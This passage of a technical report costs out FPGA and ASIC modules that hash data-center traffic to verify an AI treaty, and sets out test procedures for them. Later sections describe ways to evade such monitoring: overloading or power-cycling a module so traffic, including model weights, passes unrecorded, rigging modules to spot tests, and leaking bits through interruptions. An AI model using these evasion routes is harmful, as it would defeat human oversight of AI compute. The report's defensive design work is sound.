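The process nodes come from other sources: Courtois and colleagues for the ModMiner, the blogger mrb for ASICMiner and Butterfly Labs, and D-Central's *Bitcoin ASIC Release Timeline* for the AntMiner. The power figures are for whole machines, but fans and power supplies seem to add little. Zeptobars' *Avalon* (2013) puts the Avalon chip alone at 282 million hashes per second and about 2.5 watts, or 8.9 joules per billion hashes, compared with 9.4 for the complete machine.

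The first ASICs used about a fifth of the energy of the FPGAs, even though their transistors were two or three generations older. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much the energy per operation falls from one node to the next. By its figures, moving the ASICMiner chip from 130 nm to 65 nm would cut its energy by a factor of 2.9, and moving it to 40 nm would cut it by a factor of 5.8. At 40 nm it would use 1.3 to 2.6 joules, 16 to 38 times less than the FPGAs. The AntMiner, built on a node only slightly older than the FPGAs', used 22 to 25 times less energy than they did, without any correction for node.

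Khazraee and colleagues also modelled the most economical Bitcoin server at each node. Their designs use 1.35 joules per billion hashes at 65 nm and 0.59 at 40 nm, which is 37 and 85 times less than the ModMiner. Much of this advantage comes from running the chips at 0.52 and 0.43 volts, about half the normal level, because the energy per operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage. At normal voltage, the ratios would be about 10 and 20. An ASIC designer can lower the voltage and make up for the lost speed with extra cores, which take little area. An FPGA buyer has to stay within the manufacturer's allowed voltage range.

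For SHA-256 at similar process nodes, an FPGA probably uses 10 to 40 times as much power as an ASIC. Kuon and Rose's average ratio of 14 and Guo's ratio of 29.6 for hash functions both fall within this range.

Published efficiency figures for miners can be badly wrong and need checking. MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* lists an ASIC that runs at 336 million hashes per second and draws 2.5 watts, and gives its energy use as 7,440,000 joules per trillion hashes. Dividing the power by the speed gives 7,440, so the listed figure is too high by a factor of 1,000. The same page gives a plausible 31,214 for an FPGA miner, the ZTEX 1.15y. A reader comparing the two listings would conclude that the ASIC used 238 times as much energy per hash as the FPGA, when it used about a quarter as much.

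Courtois and colleagues also quote an ASIC at 0.35 watts per GH/s, which would make the gap 143-fold. The 0.35 figure came from a manufacturer's pre-order announcement, so it should not be treated as a measurement.

### The ratio of one for cryptography

*Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026), a recent carbon study, uses a very different ratio. It assumes that an FPGA and an ASIC with equal performance in cryptography have the same area and draw the same power. Its FPGA-to-ASIC ratios are 4 for area and 3 for power for neural networks, and 7.42 and 1.25 for image processing, all assuming a 10 nm process. If the cryptography ratio of 1 held for a verification module, the FPGA would have no power penalty.

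*GreenFPGA* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2023) had already used the study's six ratios. Both papers take them from a 2021 thesis by T. Tan, *System Level Tradeoffs Between ASIC and FPGA Accelerators*, so they count as one source for the gap. The carbon model assumes a 10 nm process, which doesn't show that anyone built both circuits at that node.

Going by the papers' description of Tan's work, the ratios may be so low because the ASICs can run a range of tasks, while the FPGA holds a circuit tailored to one task at a time. An ASIC that supports many ciphers has circuits that sit idle most of the time, which narrows the area gap. But if each core takes 35 times the area on an FPGA, the ASIC would need 34 idle cores for every active one to lose its whole area advantage. Equal power is even harder to explain, because an ASIC can switch off circuits it isn't using. A module's ASIC would need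 only one or two hash functions, so the mining data is a much better guide.

The carbon model is still useful for planning. It counts the emissions from manufacturing an FPGA once, but counts those from manufacturing an ASIC again for every new application. In one comparison for neural networks, the FPGA's carbon footprint is 164% larger than the ASIC's for one application and 46% smaller for five. If a treaty's hash function or record format changes often, each change could similarly require a new ASIC, and the financial costs follow much the same pattern.

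### A power budget for a 400 Gb/s link

Suppose a module sits in the path of a 400 Gb/s link and hashes both directions, 800 Gb/s in total. The mining data gives an estimate for the logic. Each mining attempt requires about two 512-bit blocks of SHA-256, because a miner can reuse the work on the first part of the input. For the ModMiner:

50 nanojoules ÷ 1,024 bits = 49 picojoules per bit

800 Gb/s × 49 picojoules per bit = 39 W

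That figure is for a 45 nm FPGA. By Khazraee and colleagues' scaling, a 16 nm chip such as the KU15P needs about a third as much power, or 12 watts. SHA3-256 should need less. If energy scales with the number of active LUTs and clock cycles, the core sizes measured by Knežević and colleagues imply that SHA3-256 uses about 40% as much energy per bit as SHA-256. Hashing would then take 5 watts, leaving 7 for rewriting headers, looking up connections and controlling the buffer.

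The other entries below are round planning figures. They assume 10 picojoules per bit for the transceivers, 10 watts for each of two optical modules, 20 picojoules per bit for external memory, and 5 watts of leakage in a mid-range FPGA. The memory holds only outgoing packets, but the module must write and read each one. For the ASIC, the table divides the FPGA's logic power by 14 and its leakage by 5.4, which is Kuon and Rose's estimate for hot, worst-case chips.

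| Part | FPGA module, W | ASIC module, W |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 1 |
| Transceivers | 8 | 8 |
| Optical modules | 20 | 20 |
| External memory | 16 | 16 |
| Leakage | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 46 |

The FPGA module draws about 1.3 times as much power as the ASIC module. This figure depends little on the FPGA-to-ASIC power ratio assumed for the logic. If that ratio were 38 instead of 14, the ASIC module would save less than one additional watt. The assumptions about optics and memory matter more, so an engineer should look up the power draw of those parts first, then run the trial design through the FPGA maker's power estimation software.

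The ratio would be higher for a module that monitors traffic passively through optical splitters. It needs no re-timing buffer and sends very little data, so logic makes up a larger share of its power.

### Power compared with the accelerator

A large FPGA can draw as much power as an accelerator. Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) list Intel's Agilex 7 FPGA at 220 watts, Google's TPU v4 at 190 and NVIDIA's H100 at 350. These figures are design limits for whole chips, and a module that uses part of an FPGA at a moderate clock rate should stay well below them.

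The table scales the budget to other tap positions, assuming accelerators that draw 2 kilowatts each. The network-card module doesn't re-time packets, so it needs no external memory. The module on the accelerator links uses electrical connections and needs no optics either.

| Tap position | FPGA, W | ASIC, W | Share of accelerator power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text from 100,000 accelerators, 500 Gb/s | 76 | 58 | Less than 0.0001% |
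| Network cards of one Rubin, 1.6 Tb/s | 180 | 120 | 9% or 6% |
| Accelerator links of one Rubin, 12 Tb/s | 750 | 300 | 38% or 15% |

At the north-south boundary, power is no reason to choose one chip over the other. At the network cards, an FPGA module draws 60 watts more than an ASIC module. This adds three percentage points to the share of the operator's power that the modules use, or 6 megawatts for 100,000 accelerators. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $42 per module each year, far less than the FPGA itself.

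To run FPGA modules on the accelerator links, an operator with a fixed power supply would have to switch off more than a quarter of the accelerators. The transceivers alone take 240 watts per accelerator, so even an ASIC would use a lot of power. These figures are for a 16 nm FPGA, and a newer one would use less power.

The module's power draw is higher relative to that of older accelerators. If an operator pairs a 350-watt H100 with a 400 Gb/s network card, the FPGA module for that card draws 45 watts, or 13% of the accelerator's power.

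### Why 35 times the area is not 35 times the price

Silicon makes up a small part of an FPGA's price. Khazraee and colleagues estimated that a 16 nm die of 420 square millimetres cost $74 in late 2016. If an FPGA with such a die sells for $4,000, silicon accounts for less than 2% of the price. An ASIC with one thirty-fifth of the area would save about $72 on silicon.

Even that saving is too optimistic, because an ASIC module needs transceivers too. Suppose hard blocks, such as the transceivers, fill half of the FPGA's die and take the same area on an ASIC. The other half would shrink from 210 square millimetres to 6, so the ASIC's die would be 216 square millimetres, about half the original. Pads, packaging and final tests narrow the price gap further, because their cost depends more on the chip's connections than on its logic.

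The rest of the FPGA's price covers costs that an ASIC's buyer pays separately. The FPGA's maker had to design the chip, buy the masks and write the software that produces bitstreams, and it spreads these costs over all its customers. It also adds a profit margin.

Because FPGAs come in fixed sizes, a small addition can be expensive. Hashing both directions of a 400 Gb/s link takes about 55% of a KU15P's LUTs and all 32 of its fast transceivers. Adding one more link would mean buying a larger FPGA or a second one, even though plenty of logic is left.

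*Reducing the development cost of customized hardware acceleration for cloud infrastructure* (Khazraee, 2020) puts a capable FPGA at a minimum of $1,000 and an ASIC at about a dollar. The one-dollar figure must be for a small chip, since the large dies in *Moonwalk* cost far more. Less capable FPGAs can cost much less. Bitcoin Wiki lists the ZTEX 1.15y, a complete board with four small FPGAs, at $1,304, or $326 per FPGA, but a module also needs fast transceivers.

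Distributors set prices by model, speed grade, package and order size, and large customers negotiate discounts, so a buyer needs a current quote for the chosen part. The calculations below use round figures of $4,000 for an FPGA and $200 for an ASIC.

In Bitcoin mining, which consists almost entirely of logic, the price gap between FPGAs and ASICs can be as large as the area gap. The first Avalon, an ASIC miner priced at $1,299, delivered 51 million hashes per second per dollar. Among FPGA miners, the ModMiner Quad delivered 0.75 million and Butterfly Labs' large machine 1.65 million, so the ASIC was 31 to 68 times cheaper per hash, despite its older process node. Mining is close to the worst case for an FPGA because it needs almost no communication, whereas a verification module uses much of its silicon for communication.

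### What it costs to develop an ASIC

An ASIC's non-recurring engineering cost (NRE) covers everything the buyer pays for once. Khazraee and colleagues add up six items:

- front-end labour, in which engineers write and test the circuit's code
- back-end labour, in which they turn the code into a physical layout
- licences for the design software
- licences for ready-made circuits, such as memory and PCIe interfaces
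- the masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip
- the design of the package, the circuit board and the surrounding software

The paper's totals use late-2016 prices in San Diego. The table shows them for a Bitcoin chip, which contains little except logic, and for a video chip with a fast connection to memory.

| Node | Masks | Total NRE, Bitcoin chip | Total NRE, video chip |
|---|---|---|---|
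| 130 nm | $0.29 million | $0.79 million | $2.7 million |
| 65 nm | $0.70 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | $1.8 million | $4.0 million |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $2.8 million | $5.0 million |
| 16 nm | $5.70 million | $6.5 million | $10.1 million |

A verification module is closer to the video chip, since it also needs external memory and fast interfaces. In the 28 nm version, masks account for 45% of the total cost. The licence for a PCIe interface costs about $635,000 at 28 nm and $900,000 at 16 nm. A back-end engineer costs about $13,000 a month including overhead, and the design-tool licence for that engineer costs $20,000.

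NRE estimates can vary widely. In *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*, mrb puts the NRE for a 65 nm chip at roughly half a million dollars, less than Khazraee and colleagues give for the masks alone. A treaty module would probably cost more than either estimate, because its designers also have to protect the signing key and let the other party review their work.

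Newer nodes cost even more. According to Tekmos' *Reducing the ASIC NRE*, mask costs double with each generation, although they fall as a process ages. The example below uses an NRE of $20 million, about twice the cost of the 16 nm video chip.

Khazraee and colleagues argue that many ASICs should use older nodes, because masks and licences are much cheaper and the chip is often still efficient enough. A module's power budget allows this for its logic, since hashing takes about one watt on an ASIC and doubling that would hardly matter. Transceivers limit how old the node can be, because older transistors can't drive the fastest links. An older node may therefore suit a boundary module with 25 Gb/s lanes but not one at a new accelerator's network cards.

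### The break-even volume

FPGA and ASIC modules cost the same overall when the ASIC's savings on all the units equal its NRE:

break-even volume = NRE ÷ (FPGA price − ASIC price)

With the illustrative figures:

$20,000,000 ÷ ($4,000 − $200) = 5,263 units

Below about 5,300 modules the FPGA is cheaper, and above that the ASIC is. The result depends strongly on the prices.

| NRE | FPGA price | ASIC price | Break-even volume |
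|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $4,000 | $200 | 1,316 |
| $10 million | $4,000 | $200 | 2,632 |
| $20 million | $4,000 | $200 | 5,263 |
| $20 million | $1,000 | $200 | 25,000 |
| $20 million | $10,000 | $200 | 2,041 |

Electricity savings lower the break-even volume only slightly. If an ASIC at the network cards uses 60 watts less than an FPGA for five years, it saves another $210 per module, and the break-even volume falls from 5,263 modules to about 4,990.

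The tap position largely determines whether FPGAs or ASICs are cheaper. An agreement that covers 20 data centers with five modules each needs 100 modules, which cost $400,000 as FPGAs and $20.02 million as ASICs including NRE, or about $200,000 per ASIC. One module for each of 100,000 accelerators costs $400 million in total as FPGAs and $40 million as ASICs, again including NRE. If an accelerator costs $40,000, the FPGA adds 10% to its price and the ASIC adds 1%.

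Sharing modules between accelerators may not reduce the total cost. A VP1802 can handle the network traffic of two Rubins, which would halve the number of FPGAs to 50,000. But this saves money only if the larger chip costs less than $8,000, twice the price of the smaller one in this example.

Each processor in the Secure Gateway Device belongs to one party. If both parties designed their own ASICs because they distrusted each other, they would pay the NRE twice, and the break-even volume would rise to about 10,500 chips in total.

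Revisions raise it too. Suppose changes to the treaty require several successive ASIC designs, while the parties keep the same FPGAs and load new bitstreams:

break-even volume = designs × NRE ÷ (FPGA price − designs × ASIC price)

With three designs, the break-even point is $60 million ÷ $3,400, or about 17,600 modules. For 100,000 modules, the ASIC would be much cheaper, at $120 million compared with $400 million, and the FPGA would match its cost only at the tenth design. The need for updates is therefore a strong financial argument for FPGAs in a small deployment but a weak one in a very large one.

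This calculation assumes that every FPGA lasts until the final revision. Sudarshan and colleagues (2023) give FPGAs a working life of 12 to 15 years, compared with 5 to 8 for ASICs, mostly because ASICs become obsolete sooner. But rising network speeds could also make an FPGA module obsolete within a few years, since a new bitstream can't make its transceivers faster.

### When engineers cost more than chips

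Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, with parts a comparatively small expense. At the front-end salary and overhead in *Moonwalk*, five engineers cost about $474,000 for six months. The same money would buy almost 120 FPGAs at $4,000 each, so the price of the chip hardly matters for a single prototype or for a few modules in each of a few data centers.

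The estimate doesn't apply to a deployment with one module per accelerator. With 100,000 FPGAs, the same engineering team would account for about 0.1% of the total cost. A deployed module would also need more engineering than a demonstration, including tests of tamper resistance and reviews by both parties. Most of this work is necessary for both FPGAs and ASICs, so it raises the total cost without changing the break-even point much.

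FPGA development also has a one-time cost, but a team that has written and tested the circuit for an FPGA can reuse much of that code for an ASIC. Khazraee and colleagues found that front-end labour depends on the complexity of the design and hardly at all on the node. Subtracting the whole $474,000 from the ASIC's NRE would lower the break-even volume by only about 125 units.

Time may matter more than money to a treaty's negotiators. Based on industry experience, Sudarshan and colleagues (2023) assume that an ASIC project takes one to three years and that preparing a new application for an FPGA takes two to four months. These estimates are consistent with the number of steps an ASIC requires. The parties could therefore start with FPGAs, fix the design's faults in the field, and order an ASIC once the number of modules justifies it. Khazraee describes companies that similarly test a market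 with FPGAs and switch to ASICs if demand grows.

Large buyers don't always switch from FPGAs to ASICs. Microsoft began a project with FPGAs in 2010 and, according to Khazraee, later used them as its main custom accelerators in thousands of machines. Its workloads change, so reprogramming is more useful to it than it would be for a module that hashes the same packet format for years. Still, the example shows that a buyer near the break-even volume can reasonably stay with FPGAs.

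### Between an FPGA and an ASIC

The simplest way to combine fixed and programmable circuits is to use an FPGA with as many suitable hard blocks as possible. Hard blocks avoid the power penalty of programmable logic for the functions that make up most of the power budget. They add no NRE, because the manufacturer has already paid it. But the buyer is limited to the blocks that manufacturers offer, and these are as difficult to inspect as an ASIC.

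A structured ASIC starts from a wafer on which the manufacturer has already made the transistors and some circuit blocks. The customer's circuit determines only the last wiring layers, so the customer pays for fewer masks. Reed (2016), writing for the chip company Tekmos, describes a base with several memory blocks, 256 pins and a transceiver. Reed says production takes three to four weeks, compared with four months for a shuttle run, in which several customers share a set of masks.

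A base like this has far too few transceivers for a 400 Gb/s module, but it might suit a meter on a slow, capped link or a separate signing chip. It also keeps part of the FPGA's protection against sabotage, because whoever makes the base wafers doesn't yet know the final circuit. The factory that adds the last layers does know it.

A shuttle run can lower the NRE of an ordinary ASIC. In Tekmos' example, the masks cover an area of 20 by 20 millimetres, which the factory divides into squares of 5 by 5 millimetres and sells to different customers. A customer who buys one square, a sixteenth of the area, would pay about $140,000 for the masks of a 28 nm chip instead of $2.25 million. The total NRE for the video chip would fall from $5.0 million to $2.9 million, and the break-even volume would be about 760 modules. This works only if the whole module, including its transceivers, fits into 25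 square millimetres. Each wafer also yields far fewer chips per customer than in a normal production run.

A third option is a fixed chip with a small programmable area. The penalty then applies only to the programmable share. If that share is f of the logic in the original ASIC, and the usual ratios of 35 and 14 apply:

logic area = (1 − f) + 35f

logic power = (1 − f) + 14f

| Programmable share of the logic | Area compared with an ASIC | Dynamic power compared with an ASIC |
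|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 18 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 35 | 14 |

With 5% of its logic programmable, the chip in the 400 Gb/s budget would use less than one additional watt. Its logic would be 2.7 times as large, but the original logic occupies only a few square millimetres, so the silicon would cost only a dollar or two more. The chip would still need the full NRE, so it is worth making only above roughly the same break-even volume as an ordinary ASIC.

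Deciding which circuits to make programmable is harder. For flexibility, the best choices are those that read packet headers and format the records, because networks and treaty rules change more often than hash functions. To protect against sabotage, the parties would want the hash processor in the programmable area, so that the factory doesn't know where it will be. But hashing uses much of the module's logic, so this would make the chip's logic nearly as large and power-hungry as an FPGA's. At the boundary, where a few modules are enough, the parties can avoid this conflict by buying FPGAs. With one module per accelerator, they would have to weigh the protection from sabotage against savings of hundreds of millions of dollars.

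## Testing whether a module keeps pace

The core counts and power budgets so far are calculations, and a finished module may perform worse. The parties can test the module in five steps. The first is to check the design software's timing report, because a circuit that fails the timing check may give wrong results at any traffic level.

### Timing closure

A signal has to leave one flip-flop, cross the logic and the wiring, and be steady at the next flip-flop shortly before the next clock tick. Engineers call this last margin the setup time, and whatever is left of the clock period is the slack:

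slack = clock period − (flip-flop delay + logic delay + wiring delay + setup time)

A design reaches timing closure when no path has negative slack. Timing analysis software calculates slack without running the circuit, so it also covers paths that test traffic rarely uses.

For the longest path of an FPGA test circuit, Darvishi lists delays of 0.45 nanoseconds for the flip-flop, 1.28 for logic, 0.62 for wiring and 0.18 for setup, a total of 2.53. At 300 MHz the clock period is 3.33 nanoseconds, which leaves 0.80 nanoseconds of slack. At 425 MHz, the speed Darvishi reports for the circuit, the path would be 0.18 nanoseconds too long, apparently because the reported speed leaves out the setup time.

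Data must also stay steady for a short hold time after the tick. This requirement doesn't depend on the clock period, so a slower clock fixes a setup failure but not a hold failure.

Designers can tell the software to ignore a path or to allow it two clock cycles. Some of these exceptions are justified, for example when a signal crosses between unrelated clocks, but a mistaken one hides a failing path, so both parties should review the list of exceptions as well as the result.

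A nearly full FPGA runs slower because its circuits compete for the same wires. The design software has to place connected blocks further apart and route signals around crowded areas. In Darvishi's small processor, wiring accounts for about two-thirds of the delay on the longest path. In a circuit like that, detours that added 30% to the wiring delay would add about 20% to the path's total delay, and a 300 MHz design would drop to about 250 MHz. A 400 Gb/s link would then need 36 hashing cores instead of 30, and the extra cores would fill the chip further.

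Placement also varies by chance. Across thirty builds of the same processor, slack in the slowest pipeline stage had a standard deviation of about 210 picoseconds (6% of the period at 300 MHz), compared with 15 to 17 picoseconds for the ASIC. Engineers can run the placement software with many random seeds and keep the best result, add flip-flops along the longest wires, or lower the clock speed and add cores.

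The timing report holds only for one speed grade and a stated range of temperature and voltage. On the FPGA that Kuon and Rose measured, delays were about 35% longer in the slowest grade than in the fastest. A design that just reaches 300 MHz on the fastest grade might reach only 220 MHz on the slowest, so the parties should check the grade of the chips they receive.

### Throughput and bursts

Network engineers have an established method for the second step. RFC 2544, *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Interconnect Devices* (Bradner and McQuaid, 1999), defines throughput as the fastest rate at which a device forwards every frame it receives. The tester sends frames at a fixed rate for at least 60 seconds and counts the frames that come back. If any are missing, it repeats the test at a lower rate. For Ethernet, the tester does this at seven frame sizes from 64 to 1,518 bytes.

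A module behind an optical splitter sends no frames back, so the tester has to count hashed frames instead of returned ones. Sequence numbers in the test frames show which ones are missing. To pass, the module should miss no frames at full line rate, at every frame size and in both directions at once.

The standard frame sizes do not include the worst case for SHA3-256. Suppose a module hashes every frame separately and has twelve cores at 300 MHz for a 100 Gb/s link. By the earlier formulas, it can handle all seven standard sizes, though at 64 bytes the cores are busy 99% of the time. At 136 bytes, each frame needs a second block. The link delivers 80 million of these frames per second, but the cores can hash only 75 million, so the module loses 6% of them. The parties should add frame sizes just above and below each block boundary to the test.

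A sixty-second test is also rather short. If a module runs for a minute without loss, its average loss rate could still be as high as three per minute, or about 4,300 a day, at 95% confidence. A full day without loss lowers that limit to three a day. These figures assume that losses occur at random, and a fault that appears only in the afternoon heat needs a longer test.

If the parties accept a module that can't sustain line rate at some frame size, they need to know how long a burst it can absorb. Morton, in *Updates for the Back-to-Back Frame Benchmark in RFC 2544*, corrects the burst test for the frames a device processes while the burst is still arriving:

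buffer time = burst time × (1 − measured throughput ÷ maximum frame rate)

For example, a module on a 100 Gb/s link processes 140 million short frames per second out of a possible 148.8 million, and the longest burst it can take without dropping frames is a million frames. The burst lasts 6.7 milliseconds, but the module processes most of the frames in that time, so the buffer holds only about 59,000 frames, or 0.4 milliseconds of traffic. Counting the whole burst as buffered would make the buffer appear 17 times as large as it is.

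The test equipment can limit the measured speed. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of a 400 Gb/s link on an ordinary server. When the same server generated the traffic, it reached only about 35 Gb/s with 64-byte frames, and even a separate machine could not fill the link with frames that small. The test frames also needed varied addresses, because the network card would otherwise have sent them all to one processor core.

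The frame size at which losses begin helps identify the cause. Losses only with the shortest frames suggest that the header logic or connection table is too slow. Losses at 136 bytes but not at 128 point to the hashing cores, and losses with long frames point to the memory or internal data paths. Engineers can then duplicate the slow part, or the parties can group frames before hashing.

### Checking the hashes under load

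A module can count every frame and still hash some of them wrongly. In the third step, both parties keep their own copy of the test traffic, compute all the hashes in software and compare them with the module's output. This is the Verifier's best opportunity to check the hashes, because once the module is in service, the Verifier sees the data behind only a few of them.

The parties first have to agree on exactly which bytes go into each hash. Amodo Design calls this the most important open question in its work. The hash could cover whole frames, only their contents, or messages reassembled from several frames. Any difference between the two sides' software looks like a fault in the module.

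If groups are defined only by a frame count and a module misses one frame, every later group starts one frame late and its hash is wrong. Restarting the count at agreed times, or recording the number of the first frame in each group, limits the damage to one group.

Weak light can cause errors too. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) lists as an open question whether the signal needs amplification after a splitter. If the module misreads a bit, the frame's checksum normally reveals the error, and the module must report the damaged frame instead of silently hashing it. More light or a different splitting ratio may prevent these errors.

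Even rare errors matter, because a wrong hash looks like cheating. If one hash in a million is wrong and the Verifier makes 3,200 challenges a day, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year is 69%.

Morton warns that developers may have reasons to make a device perform differently when it can detect a test. RFC 2544 specifies the frame formats and addresses used in its tests, so a rigged module could easily recognise a test. The parties should also replay recorded traffic, without telling the module's supplier when.

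### Latency, power and heat in the rack

The fourth step tests the module in the rack where it will work, at full load and next to hot accelerators. To measure latency, Bradner and McQuaid tag one frame in a two-minute stream, repeat the test at least 20 times and average the results. If the module releases packets on a fixed schedule, the test also needs to record the maximum latency, because a frame that takes too long misses its slot.

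An FPGA can measure this delay itself. *Scalable datacenter replication with mostly-synchronous consensus on hardware* (2026) describes a 100 Gb/s card with time-stamping circuits at the network interface and the host buffers. These circuits write the times into the packets. In a verification module this would change the hashes, so the module should send the times to a separate log. *LiHA* (2026), which authenticates packets with hashes, offers a guide to the size of the delay. It adds an average of 125 clock cycles per FPGA. At 300 MHz that would be about 0.4 microseconds, thousands of times shorter than the Secure Gateway Device's 10-millisecond buffer window.

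Engineers should measure power at the module's supply, with random data in the frames, because wires that carry only zeros hardly switch. If the result is far above the estimate of 61 watts for a 400 Gb/s module, they should check the optics and memory as well as the logic.

The hash comparison has to continue until the temperature settles. Hashes that are correct on a cool bench but wrong in the rack suggest that a timing path fails when the chip is hot, or that the supply voltage drops under load. Better cooling may fix this. Otherwise the engineers have to lower the clock speed and add cores, which means building a new circuit.

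### Repeating the tests

The fifth step is to repeat all the tests whenever the bitstream changes. Even a small edit to the code may lead the software to place the whole circuit differently, and a path that had plenty of slack may become the longest. Bradner and McQuaid likewise forbid changes to a device's setup between tests, except those a particular test requires.

This makes an FPGA slower to revise than it first appears. In the *LiHA* project, a full simulation took under ten minutes, but each hardware build took about five hours. The latency test alone, which covers seven frame sizes, takes almost five more hours. Engineers should therefore find most faults in simulation. The *LiHA* team also built probes into the circuit to watch its internal signals during live traffic. Engineers would have to remove such probes from a treaty module before deployment, because the probes could expose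 customers' data, and removing them produces another new circuit.

Randomising the placement to guard against sabotage adds work. If each of 100 modules has its own layout, the builds take 500 hours of computing time and every layout needs its own tests. The parties could compromise by using a few layouts and assigning them at random. Every unit of an ASIC has the same layout, but a timing fault found after manufacture may require new masks.

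### When the module falls behind

A module that can't keep up has to let traffic pass unrecorded or hold it back. Holding it back creates back-pressure, in which the module stops accepting data, its neighbours' buffers fill, and eventually the servers have to wait. ZipCPU (2023), an FPGA engineer's blog, gives back-pressure as the reason its 10 Gb/s switch needed a special internal packet protocol. The standard protocol allows a receiver to stop accepting data indefinitely, but an incoming network link may keep delivering it.

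If the module lets traffic pass when it is overloaded, the Prover has a reason to overload it on purpose. An overload of 80 seconds is long enough to send a one-terabyte model over a 100 Gb/s link. The Prover also controls the electricity, so the parties should include RFC 2544's reset test, which cuts the power for ten seconds. If the module sits behind a splitter, traffic can continue while the module is off, so 125 gigabytes could pass in that time, and more while the FPGA reloads its bitstream.

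Stopping traffic protects the record but exposes the module to attack. An outsider could flood it with short packets to shut down the data center, and a Verifier who supplied the hash processor could stall it during a crisis. Interruptions can also carry messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the point at which an answer of up to 8,000 tokens breaks off can encode 13 bits. At normal hardware failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak only about a kilobit a day this way, but if the module often stopped traffic, more could leak unnoticed.

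A small allowance for unrecorded traffic seems the best compromise at the north-south boundary. An allowance of one gigabyte per day would let the module miss 80 milliseconds of full-rate traffic on a 100 Gb/s link before it had to stop the flow. Stealing a one-terabyte model through the gaps would then take almost three years. The module would need a separate counter for the missing bytes and would have to report every gap.

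### What has run so far

The Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues would have to run 26 times faster to keep up with a capped 1 Gb/s link, about 13,000 times faster for the 500 Gb/s of worst-case text, and 41,000 times faster for one Rubin's network cards. Much of this gap comes from using Python. Cankaya and colleagues cite a Google system in which one ordinary server processes 37 Gb/s, almost a thousand times the simulation's speed.

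Amodo Design ran the closest hardware test, hashing live traffic on a 32-core server. With frames of 1,500 bytes or more, two kinds of keyed hash kept up with nearly the full 400 Gb/s. BLAKE3, the only function in the test that works without a secret key, kept up only with 9,000-byte frames. At 64, 128 and 512 bytes, every function lost packets. The same server had hashed 64-byte inputs at over 400 Gb/s when the data was already in memory, so a test of the hashing alone would not have revealed the packet loss. A network processor's encryption engine reached only 162 Gb/s because each frame had to cross its memory twice.

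Amodo Design concludes that putting a server on every link is probably unacceptable above 10,000 links, and that some plans will need FPGAs or ASICs. Its own FPGA prototype is still future work. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the company has also limited the bandwidth of server trays with network processors. This demonstrates a form of metering and enforcement, but not hashing.

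Traffic capture is further along. FMADIO's *Full 100G Packet Capture* advertises a device that records 148.8 million packets per second, the maximum for a 100 Gb/s link, and can generate traffic at line rate. Altera presents an FPGA design that records 100 Gb/s to solid-state drives without loss. CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, uses open-source FPGA designs to monitor tapped links. None of these systems hashes the traffic for a second party that distrusts the first.

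No published test seems to show an FPGA module hashing all traffic at 100 Gb/s with zero loss at every frame size while both parties check the results. *Fides*, an open-source verification testbed, is software only and runs on simulated workloads. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes technical demonstrations as in their infancy and asks for FPGA engineers. A first demonstration could be as small as the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, with one inference server, one FPGA device and one verification server. On a 100 Gb/s link, thirteen SHA3-256 cores at 300 MHz should be just enough to pass the throughput test in one direction, and commercial equipment can already generate the traffic.
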